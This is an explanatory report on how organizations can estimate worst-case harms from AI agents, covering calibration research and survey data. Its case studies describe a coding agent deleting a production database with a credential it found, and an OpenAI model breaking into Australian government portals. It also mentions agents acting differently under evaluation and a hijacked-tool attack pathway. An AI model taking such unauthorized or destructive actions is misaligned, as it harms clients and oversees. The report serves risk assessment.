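# Eliciting credible worst-case harms from organizations that deploy AI agents

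## What a worst-case estimate is and what can distort it

A worst-case estimate is a judgment, made in advance, of how much harm an activity could do if it went badly. Engineers prepare these estimates for dams and chemical plants, insurers for buildings, and governments for pandemics and floods. As companies and public bodies hand more work to AI agents, their boards, insurers and regulators need these estimates for agents too.

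An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, moving money or changing records, with limited human intervention. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, lists external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning workflow as the components around the model. These let the system observe its surroundings and act on them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, note that people can check a text before they use it, while an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone can step in.

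The deploying organization is the body that puts an agent to work on its own systems or customers. It often did not build the underlying model. A payroll company, for example, knows its records and clients well but knows the model only as a service it buys, while the model's developer knows the model but not the company's records or clients. Even inside the company, the person who set up the agent's passwords seldom knows how much harm a missed payday would cause. Elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing out these pieces of knowledge and combining them, usually with numbers. O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), describes the result as a probability distribution, which gives the possible values of an uncertain quantity and the chance of each.

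### Four meanings of "worst case"

Some distortion comes from the question itself, because "worst case" has at least four meanings in professional use. A manager who answers honestly using the mildest meaning can still mislead the board.

A worst-case estimate can mean the worst conceivable outcome, in which everything that can go wrong does. Property insurers use a version of this called the maximum possible loss, which MyNewMarkets' *Maximum possible loss vs maximum probable* explains as the destruction of the entire building and everything inside. That loss is limited to what is there, but the harm from an agent that can send money or messages to outsiders has no obvious limit, so the estimate depends largely on the imagination of whoever gives it.

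To plan for emergencies, the UK government uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses the same approach for health hazards, warns against reading the scenario as the most likely outcome. Official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) asks for a scenario that is "challenging yet plausible", so that officials can compare risks on the same footing. The scenario depends mostly on what planners count as plausible, and the UK has panels of experts to challenge that judgment for each scenario.

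Banks and insurers tend to use "worst case" to mean a high quantile. A quantile is a value that the loss stays at or below with a stated probability. Losses exceed the 95th percentile one time in twenty and the 99th one time in a hundred. High quantiles lie in the tail, the rare, extreme end of the range of possible losses. Insurers also express quantiles as return periods. A loss with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year is a "100-year loss" because the average wait for a larger one is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 years if the years are independent, according to the documentation for aggregate, a software library for modelling insurance losses. The phrase sounds more reassuring than it should, since the chance of at least one larger loss within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent.

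Finally, people may use "worst case" to mean the loss if safeguards fail. Fire underwriters have long distinguished this from the loss if safeguards work. In aggregate's example of a large office building, a fire might destroy four to six floors if the protection systems work, and everything within the four walls if they do not. The larger figure assumes that the protection systems fail and doesn't measure how often that happens.

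Even specialists mix these meanings up. In *Is "Probable Maximum Loss" (PML) a Useful Concept?* (1969), McGuinness reported on a four-year study in which he collected definitions of probable maximum loss from more than a hundred underwriters and underwriting executives, no two of whom fully agreed. Definitions still differ. The one from aggregate assumes that all critical protection systems work, while Arundel's, in *Why is mining like insurance*, assumes that a major one is out of action. Organizations that deploy AI agents will probably be no more consistent when first asked for a worst case, since insurers disagree even with a century of fire claims to draw on.

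### The same risk in numbers

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a payroll company lets an agent maintain its database and prepare payments. The table lists everything that could happen in one year, with the total harm to everyone, including clients and their employees.

| What happens in the year | Chance | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
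| Nothing of note | 70% | $0 | 100% |
| Wrong entries, which staff correct | 20% | $50,000 | 30% |
| The payroll system is down for a day | 7% | $500,000 | 10% |
| The agent deletes the database; staff restore it from backups | 2.5% | $4 million | 3% |
| The agent deletes the database and the backups fail | 0.45% | $40 million | 0.5% |
| The agent also sends clients' money to the wrong accounts | 0.05% | $400 million | 0.05% |

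The average is the sum of each loss multiplied by its chance: $10,000 + $35,000 + $100,000 + $180,000 + $200,000 = $525,000 a year. The 95th percentile is $500,000, slightly below the average, while the 99th is $4 million and the 99.9th is $40 million. When most of the harm is in the tail, even a high percentile can be a fairly mild estimate.

The reasonable worst-case scenario depends on how rare an event the assessor is willing to consider. If the assessor excludes anything rarer than once in 200 years, it is the deleted database, a $4 million loss, but with a cutoff of once in 1,000 years, it is the failed backups, a $40 million loss. The loss if the backups fail is also $40 million, however likely that failure is. The worst conceivable outcome is $400 million, but only because the table lists no larger loss. The same company, with the same knowledge and no intent to deceive, could give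 its board a figure as low as $500,000 or as high as $400 million.

Suppose the company overlooked the outcomes in the last two rows and counted those years as uneventful. The average would drop from $525,000 to $145,000, but the 95th and 99th percentiles would not change. An organization can therefore report a correct 99th percentile even if it has missed its two worst outcomes.

### What makes an estimate credible

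An estimate is credible when someone who did not make it has good grounds to rely on it. It needs to specify a probability level, a time period, and a harm pathway, state its assumptions about safeguards, include harm to outsiders as well as to the organization, and be checkable in some way. A large estimate is not necessarily credible. McGuinness pointed out that underwriters who guess too high waste money on reinsurance, although he preferred to err on the side of caution.

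The definitions he collected did not include a probability level. He argued that the term could have no precise meaning without one, so he defined the maximum loss as a quantile, the share of a property's value that the loss stays within in a stated proportion of cases. The period matters just as much. In the payroll example, a loss of $40 million or more has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring in one year and about a 2.5 percent chance over five. The UK government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because malicious threats change faster.

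"Per year" and "per incident" are also easy to confuse. Suppose another agent causes an average of five incidents a year, at random times, and only one incident in a hundred exceeds a certain loss. The chance that at least one incident in a year exceeds that loss is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.01), or 4.9 percent, which a board that thinks in years would count as about one in twenty rather than one in a hundred.

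A harm pathway is a sequence of steps from an agent's action to a loss. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe one for a purchasing agent with broad access to an organization's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Anyone who doubts the resulting figure can ask about a particular step, such as whether a payment above a certain size needs a human signature. The pathway should also include any assumptions about safeguards. Readers who see "$4 million if the backups work" know to test the backups, which they might not do if the estimate were only "$4 million".

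When an organization estimates its own exposure, it tends to leave out harm to outsiders. If contracts cap the payroll company's liability at $5 million, its own loss from the failed backups may be only slightly more than that, and clients and their employees bear the rest of the $40 million. An insurer that covers only the company may be satisfied with the smaller figure, but a regulator should want the total.

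Checking estimates is the hardest requirement to meet. McGuinness wanted insurers to record every underwriter's estimate, subtract it from the actual loss when a claim came in, and show each underwriter the average error and its spread. This works where claims are common. For a loss that comes once in 200 years, there are almost no outcomes to compare with the estimates, and people may be tempted to rely on the procedure instead. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that experts, multiple opinions and formal techniques all raise people's confidence in a safety analysis, and ask whether that confidence is justified. Estimates of rare losses usually have to be checked indirectly, for instance by scoring the same people on related questions whose answers will soon be known.

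### Three sources of error

Estimates of extreme harm go wrong for three broad reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Anchoring and overconfidence can both distort a worst-case estimate. Anchoring is the pull of a number or example already in mind on a later estimate. A manager who remembers a $20,000 outage, for example, starts from that figure and adjusts upward too little. Overconfidence here means giving ranges so narrow that the truth falls outside them more often than the estimator said it would. Someone whose ranges should contain the truth nine times in ten, but do so only five times in ten, is overconfident even if they seem modest.

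Motives can also distort an estimate. Wishful thinking is judging an outcome less likely or less severe because one wants it to be so. Deliberate understatement is reporting a lower figure than one privately believes, perhaps to keep a project from being cancelled or an insurance premium from rising. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because the difference is whether the person believes the figure.

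A missing pathway can also distort an estimate. This is a sequence of steps to a loss that the estimator leaves off the list, like the two lost rows in the payroll table. An estimator who is honest and well trained in probability can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred this way.

### Why AI agents are hard to assess

A worst-case estimate is especially likely to miss pathways to harm when it covers an agent, because the damage an agent can do depends more on its surroundings than on its task. Bengio and colleagues describe three features of those surroundings. Criticality is the importance of the systems the agent deals with, such as a power grid, a financial system or a cloud platform. Access is the resources and channels it can use to affect the world, including the internet and other software. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take, such as executing code or initiating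 payments. For a worst case, it is prudent to include anything the agent could do with credentials it finds while working. The report links these features to the severity of a loss of control, in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible. The same reasoning seems to apply to smaller failures. For example, a payroll agent that misreads an instruction can do far more harm if it can erase the database than if it can only read it.

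Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argue that a malfunction in a high-stakes setting is likely to have more severe consequences, though it is not necessarily more likely to happen. They compare two military uses of AI: transliterating archive documents and helping to select targets. A good record in transliteration is therefore weak evidence about the worst case in targeting, even if the model is the same.

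An organization could in principle look up all three features, but few know what their agents can reach, because agents work through access controls that engineers designed for people and conventional software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a user who signs in with one common type of access token. The agent can then use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every code repository the user can access. Hardly anyone who asks an agent to fix one bug has such broad access in mind. The paper also cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1 percent of the permissions they held. An assessor who judges an agent by what earlier users did with the same permissions will miss nearly everything it could do.

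Even a complete list of an agent's permissions would not be enough to establish the worst case. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that permissions that look harmless individually can combine into a risk that reviewing them one by one does not capture. His argument is theoretical, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have a similar concern that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences and turn a minor error into a major one. They conclude that this unpredictability makes it difficult to assess the risks fully before deployment. Testing is less helpful because, as the agencies also note, some agents behave differently during evaluation.

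## Two AI agent incidents: a deleted database and a breached health portal

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The founder had not known that the agent could access anything capable of doing this. Eight weeks later, an agent at OpenAI broke into an Australian government health portal. PocketOS could have worked out most of its worst case from its own files and its hosting provider's documentation, but OpenAI could not have done the same because the systems at risk belonged to other people.

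### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production data. The volume held the live database, and a single request took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups on the same volume.

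The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment processor was still billing some newer clients who were missing from the restored database, a problem he expected to take weeks to fix. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

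Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive both told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. When Crane wrote his post, roughly 30 hours after the deletion, his clients were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Some accounts describe those 30 hours as an outage. The clients lacked the last three months of records for about two days.

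Much of this account relies on Crane's word. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He also confirms that deletions requested this way took effect immediately, although customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, while conceding that Railway did not make it obvious which one to pick. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters whether or not a customer sets up backups.

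The details about the routine task, the credential mismatch, the three-month-old backup and the trouble at the rental counters all come from Crane, an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. His post is inconsistent in places. For example, he quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive, then complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly. He quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a language model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it.

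The recorded size of the loss depends on when the record was written. The first report from the technology site Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), called the data irretrievable. Its follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), said the data had been restored, apparently in full. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, mentions the recovery. The OECD's machine-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery. An analyst who took loss figures from that entry would count as lost three months of records that PocketOS got back.

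### What PocketOS could have known the day before

If an insurer had asked Crane on April 23 for his worst case, he would probably have given a mild answer, since he told ABC News afterward, "I thought we were protected." The table lists what he would have needed to find out.

| Question | Who or what could answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which credentials can the agent find? | A search of the files it can read | A Railway token, in an unrelated file |
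| What can the token do? | Railway's staff, or a trial on a disposable project | Anything in the account, including deleting production data |
| Where are the backups? | Railway's documentation | On the same volume as the database |
| How old is the newest copy elsewhere? | PocketOS's own records | Three months |
| Could Railway recover a deleted volume? | Railway's staff | Unclear even 30 hours after the deletion |
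| How likely is the agent to delete something unasked? | Nobody | Earlier cases existed, but no rate |

With the first four answers, Crane could have described almost exactly how the harm later happened. One unrequested deletion could remove the database and its backups, and clients would have to work from records three months out of date. He could probably have collected those answers within a day or two.

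An ordinary inventory would most likely have missed the danger of the token, because people tend to list credentials by purpose, and "token for domain changes" sounds harmless. Crane wrote that he would never have stored it had he known what it could do. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* is less forgiving and questions why the company kept a token there at all. To identify the worst case, the inventory has to record what each credential can do, and someone has to test that or ask the provider.

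Such a list would also have shown that the agent could have done more damage than it did. Abdelwahab writes that the token had Railway's widest scope, which covers everything in a customer's account across all workspaces. PocketOS lost one volume. An assessor who takes that loss as the worst case for a similar company would still underestimate the possible harm.

An organization can lose every record added since its newest separate backup. At PocketOS, about 90 days of records were at risk. A weekly backup stored elsewhere would have reduced that to seven days at most, whatever the agent did on Railway.

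PocketOS could not have answered the last two questions from an inventory. If Railway could recover the data, the loss was about two days of disruption. If it could not, three months of records were permanently lost. PocketOS had no promise of recovery, so the second figure was the right one to give an insurer, even though the first is what happened. Other customers may not have been able to count on recovery either. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost a database was told that Railway could do nothing unless he had made or enabled backups himself. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer. That one reply may not reflect Railway's policy.

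Crane looked for earlier cases and found some. He wrote that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files despite explicit instructions to halt, and he mentions a deletion at another organization that cost $57,000. These cases were enough to put unrequested deletion on a list of pathways to harm, but they can't be used to estimate its probability because nobody had counted the sessions in which agents deleted nothing. PocketOS had also written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands, and anyone who relied on those rules to prevent a deletion would have underestimated how likely one was. Crane now regards such rules as advice to the model and wants the systems that the agent calls to enforce the limits.

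### A portal on nobody's list

OpenAI both built and ran the agent in the Australian case. During internal training and evaluation, it asked an experimental model to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI did not intend to release the model, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The model had trouble finding the figure. Early on June 19, Australian time, it gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Researchers use the portal for aggregate data.

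*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Crane noticed his loss within minutes, but OpenAI took weeks to notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and messages tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The team was reviewing old runs because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share code, in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, 29 days after August 12. It used an address for security tips from the public, which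 staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Staff saw the message on September 11 and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19, and the public on September 24.

Early descriptions of the breach, from both OpenAI and the government, were milder than later ones. In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agents' activity at three other public bodies as apparently normal. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that a model had retrieved system settings and logs from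 a state crime statistics bureau, and that agents had used an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the department on September 10 but the crime bureau only on September 18. Because an organization can understate an event that has already happened, its estimates of possible future harms deserve at least as much doubt.

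An inventory of OpenAI's credentials would not have helped on June 18, because the agent gained access through the portal's poor security. OpenAI knew that the model lacked some safeguards and could reach live websites, so it could have concluded that the agent might get into any poorly secured site. It could not have known how critical each of those sites was. The portal was an old system that held non-sensitive statistics, which seems to be the main reason the harm stayed small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and described its direct implications as minor, but added that they might be more serious in other areas. A worst case for this agent should therefore have assumed a site that held sensitive data, such as patients' records.

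OpenAI itself faced political consequences. It apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and an executive repeated the apology before parliament on October 6. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that by November the government had accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and was planning an AI regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that do not report incidents rapidly. An estimate that counted only data loss would have missed these consequences. The late notice made them worse, and Albanese complained about the delay and the manner of the notice as well as the breach.

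### What surveys of deploying organizations add

Two incidents show what can happen but not how often. Organizations tend to turn to surveys for that. The most relevant one from 2026 is *Agents Without Guardrails*, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) prepared for Cequence Security, a company that sells security products for AI agents. The 202 respondents made IT or security decisions at organizations that had at least 1,000 employees and were using or assessing agents. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that 91 percent of respondents worked in technology functions and 71 percent were at organizations headquartered in North America.

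EMA asked whether an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access, and 65 percent of respondents reported that one had. Of all respondents, 29 percent reported measurable organizational impact, and 36 percent reported a near miss, in which someone caught the action before it had a material impact. Just over a third knew of no such action. "Measurable impact" could mean data exposure or financial, operational or reputational consequences. EMA does not break the answers down by type or severity, so the 29 percent could include both a brief slowdown and a deleted database.

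Thirty-two percent of the organizations could automatically detect and stop an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55 percent could detect one within hours but needed people to contain it. Even a response within minutes would have been too late at PocketOS. Seven of the 202 organizations usually first learned of trouble from a customer or partner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

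These percentages are weak base rates. Cequence benefits if the problem looks large, and a sponsor can influence whom the researchers approach and how they word the options. People who agree to answer a survey about agent security may also have had more trouble with agents than those who decline. But the survey could also undercount incidents. In the same sample, 47 percent had no automated, central inventory of their agents and 46 percent could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days, so some who reported no incident may have had one without knowing it.

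Even an unbiased 29 percent would be hard for an insurer to use, because it is a share of organizations and an insurer needs a rate per agent per year. If every organization ran one agent, each agent would have a 29 percent chance of an impact over whatever period the respondents had in mind. If every organization ran 50 agents with equal and independent chances, each agent's chance would be 1 − 0.71^(1/50), or about 0.7 percent. The survey result is consistent with both figures, which differ by a factor of about 40.

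The survey is more useful as evidence of how little organizations know about their agents' access. About 94 percent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, as Crane presumably would have been on April 23, but only 33 percent gave new agents just the access their task required.

The answer also depends on who is asked. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners worldwide about whether their organizations had tools or processes to respond to certain kinds of AI misuse, including hidden instructions that trick a model into unauthorized actions. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 65 percent of top executives answered yes, compared with 35 percent of staff and technicians. The survey's sponsor, the software company OpenText, sells security software, but that interest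 does not obviously explain a gap between executives and staff who answered the same question. A board that asks only its executives how well the organization could contain an agent will probably get a more reassuring answer than staff would give.

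## How often reality exceeds people's extreme estimates

Executives and their staff are both likely to underestimate the worst harm their AI agents could cause. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested people's extreme estimates by asking them for ranges for quantities whose true values are known, then counting how often the true value falls outside the range.

### Ranges that should fail one time in fifty

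Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, describe experiments that they first wrote up in 1969. Students in Harvard Business School courses, who already knew the basics of decision analysis, gave percentiles for ten unknown quantities, such as the number of eggs produced in a year. Some gave the 1st and 99th percentiles, while others answered the same questions with differently worded extremes. The truth should fall outside the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles 2 percent of the time. It fell outside 46 percent of the time, according to *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of this and later studies.

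| Extremes the students gave | Share of answers that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values | 0%, read literally | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | No fixed share | 38% |

The wording of the question made little difference. When students gave one-in-a-thousand extremes, the true value fell outside them 200 times as often as it should have. A board that asks for a "one in a thousand" loss instead of a "one in a hundred" loss may therefore get much the same figure.

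People's middle ranges are also too narrow. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's finding that twice as many true values fell outside the students' middle 50% ranges as inside, when the numbers should have been equal. The post also reproduces a graph from a 1977 study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, in which seven geotechnical engineers predicted how high a test embankment could rise before it collapsed. None of their 50% ranges contained the actual height.

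Across the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20 to 50 percent of true values typically fell outside the ranges that people had given as 98 percent certain to contain them. More information did not necessarily help. In one study, people received long historical records with each question, such as eight years of consumer prices, and 42 percent of the true values still fell outside their ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had copied the lowest and highest values from the record.

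Weather forecasters sometimes did much better. In two studies, they gave ranges meant to have a 75% chance of containing the next day's high temperature. The actual temperature fell outside these ranges 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other, close to the ideal 25%. Forecasters make such predictions daily and learn the answer the next day, but the review could not establish that this was why they did better. Another group of forecasters, who predicted temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, did about as badly as students.

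Training helped students somewhat. Alpert and Raiffa showed three more groups their results and urged them to set their extreme estimates further apart. Misses fell from 39 to 23 percent in two of the groups combined and from 21 to 9 percent in the third. Even the 9 percent rate was more than four times the target.

An insurer that instead widens every range it receives can't use one correction for everyone, because Alpert and Raiffa found too much variation between people and between questions. This is one reason Cooke's method scores each expert on questions with known answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues add that experts who suspect a correction may adjust their answers to offset it. They also warn about analyses that combine estimates at several levels, as a 1974 study of American nuclear reactors did, because the errors compound if every range is too narrow. An estimate of a harm pathway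 with five uncertain steps has the same weakness.

### Chief financial officers and the stock market

Senior finance executives also set their extremes too close together when predicting the stock market, though they follow it for work and may have more at stake than students answering trivia. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used quarterly surveys of these executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also gave a low return, with a 1-in-10 chance that the market would do worse, and a high one, with a 1-in-10 chance that it would do better. The actual return should have fallen between the two 80 percent of the time, but it did so in 36.3 percent of more than 13,000 forecasts.

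The low figure is the closest thing in the survey to a worst case. The executives' average low figure for a 1-in-10 bad year was a loss of 2.7 percent. The historical figure for 1950 to 2011, which was available to them, was a loss of 13.4 percent. Actual returns fell below the executives' low figures 30.5 percent of the time, about three times the intended 10 percent.

Returns also came in above the high figures 33.2 percent of the time, so wishful thinking does not explain the misses well. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), which used a longer run of the same survey, found that the average forecast and the average return were both about 5 percent. The executives' error was in how narrow they made their ranges. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the narrow ranges either. Ben-David and colleagues asked how many years $1 would take to reach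 $1 million if it doubled annually, and executives who answered badly did not give noticeably narrower ranges.

The sample is effectively smaller than 13,000 forecasts, because everyone who answered in a given quarter faced the same market outcome. The forecasts cover only about ten years of returns, including the 2008 crash. Usually only 5 to 8 percent of the executives contacted replied. But even in the calm years from 2003 to 2006, the ranges contained the actual return just 59 percent of the time, and in the surveys from late 2011 to 2017 that Boutros and colleagues added, they did so 24 percent of the time.

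Boutros and colleagues also followed individual executives to see whether they learned from misses. After a miss, the average executive widened the next range by about 2 percentage points, though the typical range was some 26 points too narrow. Executives widened their ranges by 3 points after the first miss and had stopped widening them by the ninth. Those with the poorest early records adjusted least. Experiencing incidents may therefore not be enough to correct an organization's estimates of what its agents could do, especially if the people making the estimates are sure of themselves.

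### IT projects and the fat tail

IT projects are closer to the work of deploying an agent. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had expected, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate because a minority ran far over budget. Of all the projects, 495, or 10.6 percent, cost more than double their estimates. The paper gives this share as 26.5 percent, but that figure counts only the 1,870 projects that overran at all, as *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains.

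These overruns show how bad an outcome a worst case has to cover. They do not show directly that managers' worst cases were too mild, because the budgets were "most likely" figures, usually with a contingency of no more than 15 percent. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) comes nearer to a direct test by comparing 1,355 public projects with a conventional risk model. The model implied that nearly 99 in 100 would finish between 30 percent under budget and 25 percent over, but 18 percent overran by more than 25 percent.

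The conventional model failed because it had a thin tail, in which the chance of a larger value soon becomes negligible. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is twice as tall as the tallest person in a crowded stadium. In a fat tail, the chance falls slowly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to projects that cost more than double their estimate. In this power law, the chance of exceeding x times the estimate is proportional to x^(−1.3), so each doubling of x multiplies the chance by about 0.41. If 10.6 percent of projects cost more than twice their estimate, about 4.3 percent should cost more than four times and 1.7 percent more than eight times.

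A short record gives little warning of such a tail. Suppose a company has recorded 20 incidents with its agents, each costing at least $10,000, and that the losses follow this power law. The median worst loss is the amount that all 20 losses have a one-half chance of staying below. Each incident then has a 1 − 0.5^(1/20), or 3.4 percent, chance of exceeding that amount, which is therefore $10,000 × 0.034^(−1/1.3), or about $135,000. The table compares this power law with a thin-tailed exponential distribution scaled to give the same median worst loss.

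| | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of the worst of 20 incidents | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| Average loss when an incident exceeds $135,000 | $174,000 | $583,000 |
| Chance that such an incident exceeds $270,000 | 3% | 41% |
| Loss that one incident in 1,000 exceeds | $275,000 | $2 million |

If 20 past incidents and the next one are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance of setting a new record with either tail, but the size of that record depends on the tail. A company that uses its worst incident so far as its estimate of the one-in-a-thousand loss would underestimate that loss by a factor of 2 with the thin tail and a factor of 15 with the fat one. Twenty incidents would rarely be enough for the company to tell which tail it faced.

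The real tail may be fatter still. For part of their data, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a distribution with a tail so fat that it has no finite average. The average of such data tends to climb as more are added, because a new extreme eventually outweighs everything before it. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares IT with 22 other types of project and finds that none has a fatter tail. But some of the most extreme ratios involve little money. The highest in the 2022 study came from a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

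Nobody knows whether losses from AI agents have the same tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that IT overruns are so uneven because the parts of a system depend on one another. Their computer simulation, in which trouble in one of 300 components spread to linked components, produced a similar pattern. An agent with access to several connected systems could plausibly spread trouble the same way. Being new is no reason to give agents a milder worst case, even if a manager doubts that comparisons with older projects are useful. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, 2025) reports that, in a study of 219 projects, cost overruns were larger where leaders saw their project as more unique, though this may be because unusual projects are harder.

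### Anchoring on a number already in mind

A company's worst incident so far can also become an anchor. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

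The anchoring effect has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested four other anchoring questions, including the height of Mount Everest, on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found the effect on all four questions, and it was larger each time than in the original experiment.

An accurate, relevant number can also be an anchor. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. As a reference point, they gave some participants the true figure for motor accidents, about 50,000, and others the true figure for electrocution, about 1,000. Those given the electrocution figure made lower estimates for most other causes. A report of a $57,000 loss at another organization, like the one Crane found, could lower an estimate in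 the same way, even if every detail is correct.

Warnings and incentives reduce anchoring only in some circumstances. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce it. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered students in Nairobi bonuses worth more than a month's income. The students worked longer on the questions but remained about as anchored. Epley and Gilovich found in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) that warnings and payments reduced anchoring when people had thought of the starting point themselves and knew which way to adjust, but not when the experimenter had supplied the starting point.

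An insurer's form that asks for a worst-case estimate should not include an example figure. If the form offers "for example, $1 million", warning managers about its influence or pressing them to think further is unlikely to remove that influence. These measures may help a manager who starts from a remembered $20,000 outage, because that manager knows the worst case must be higher.

In an early experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, the true value fell outside students' 98% ranges 8 percent of the time when they gave their middle estimates first, and 16 percent of the time when they began with the extremes. Many interviewers ask for the extremes first so that a best guess cannot become the anchor, and the four-step question format that some expert panels use also begins this way. One experiment with students is too little to settle which order is better, but it doesn't support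 the idea that starting with the extremes will fix ranges that are too narrow.

### The space shuttle

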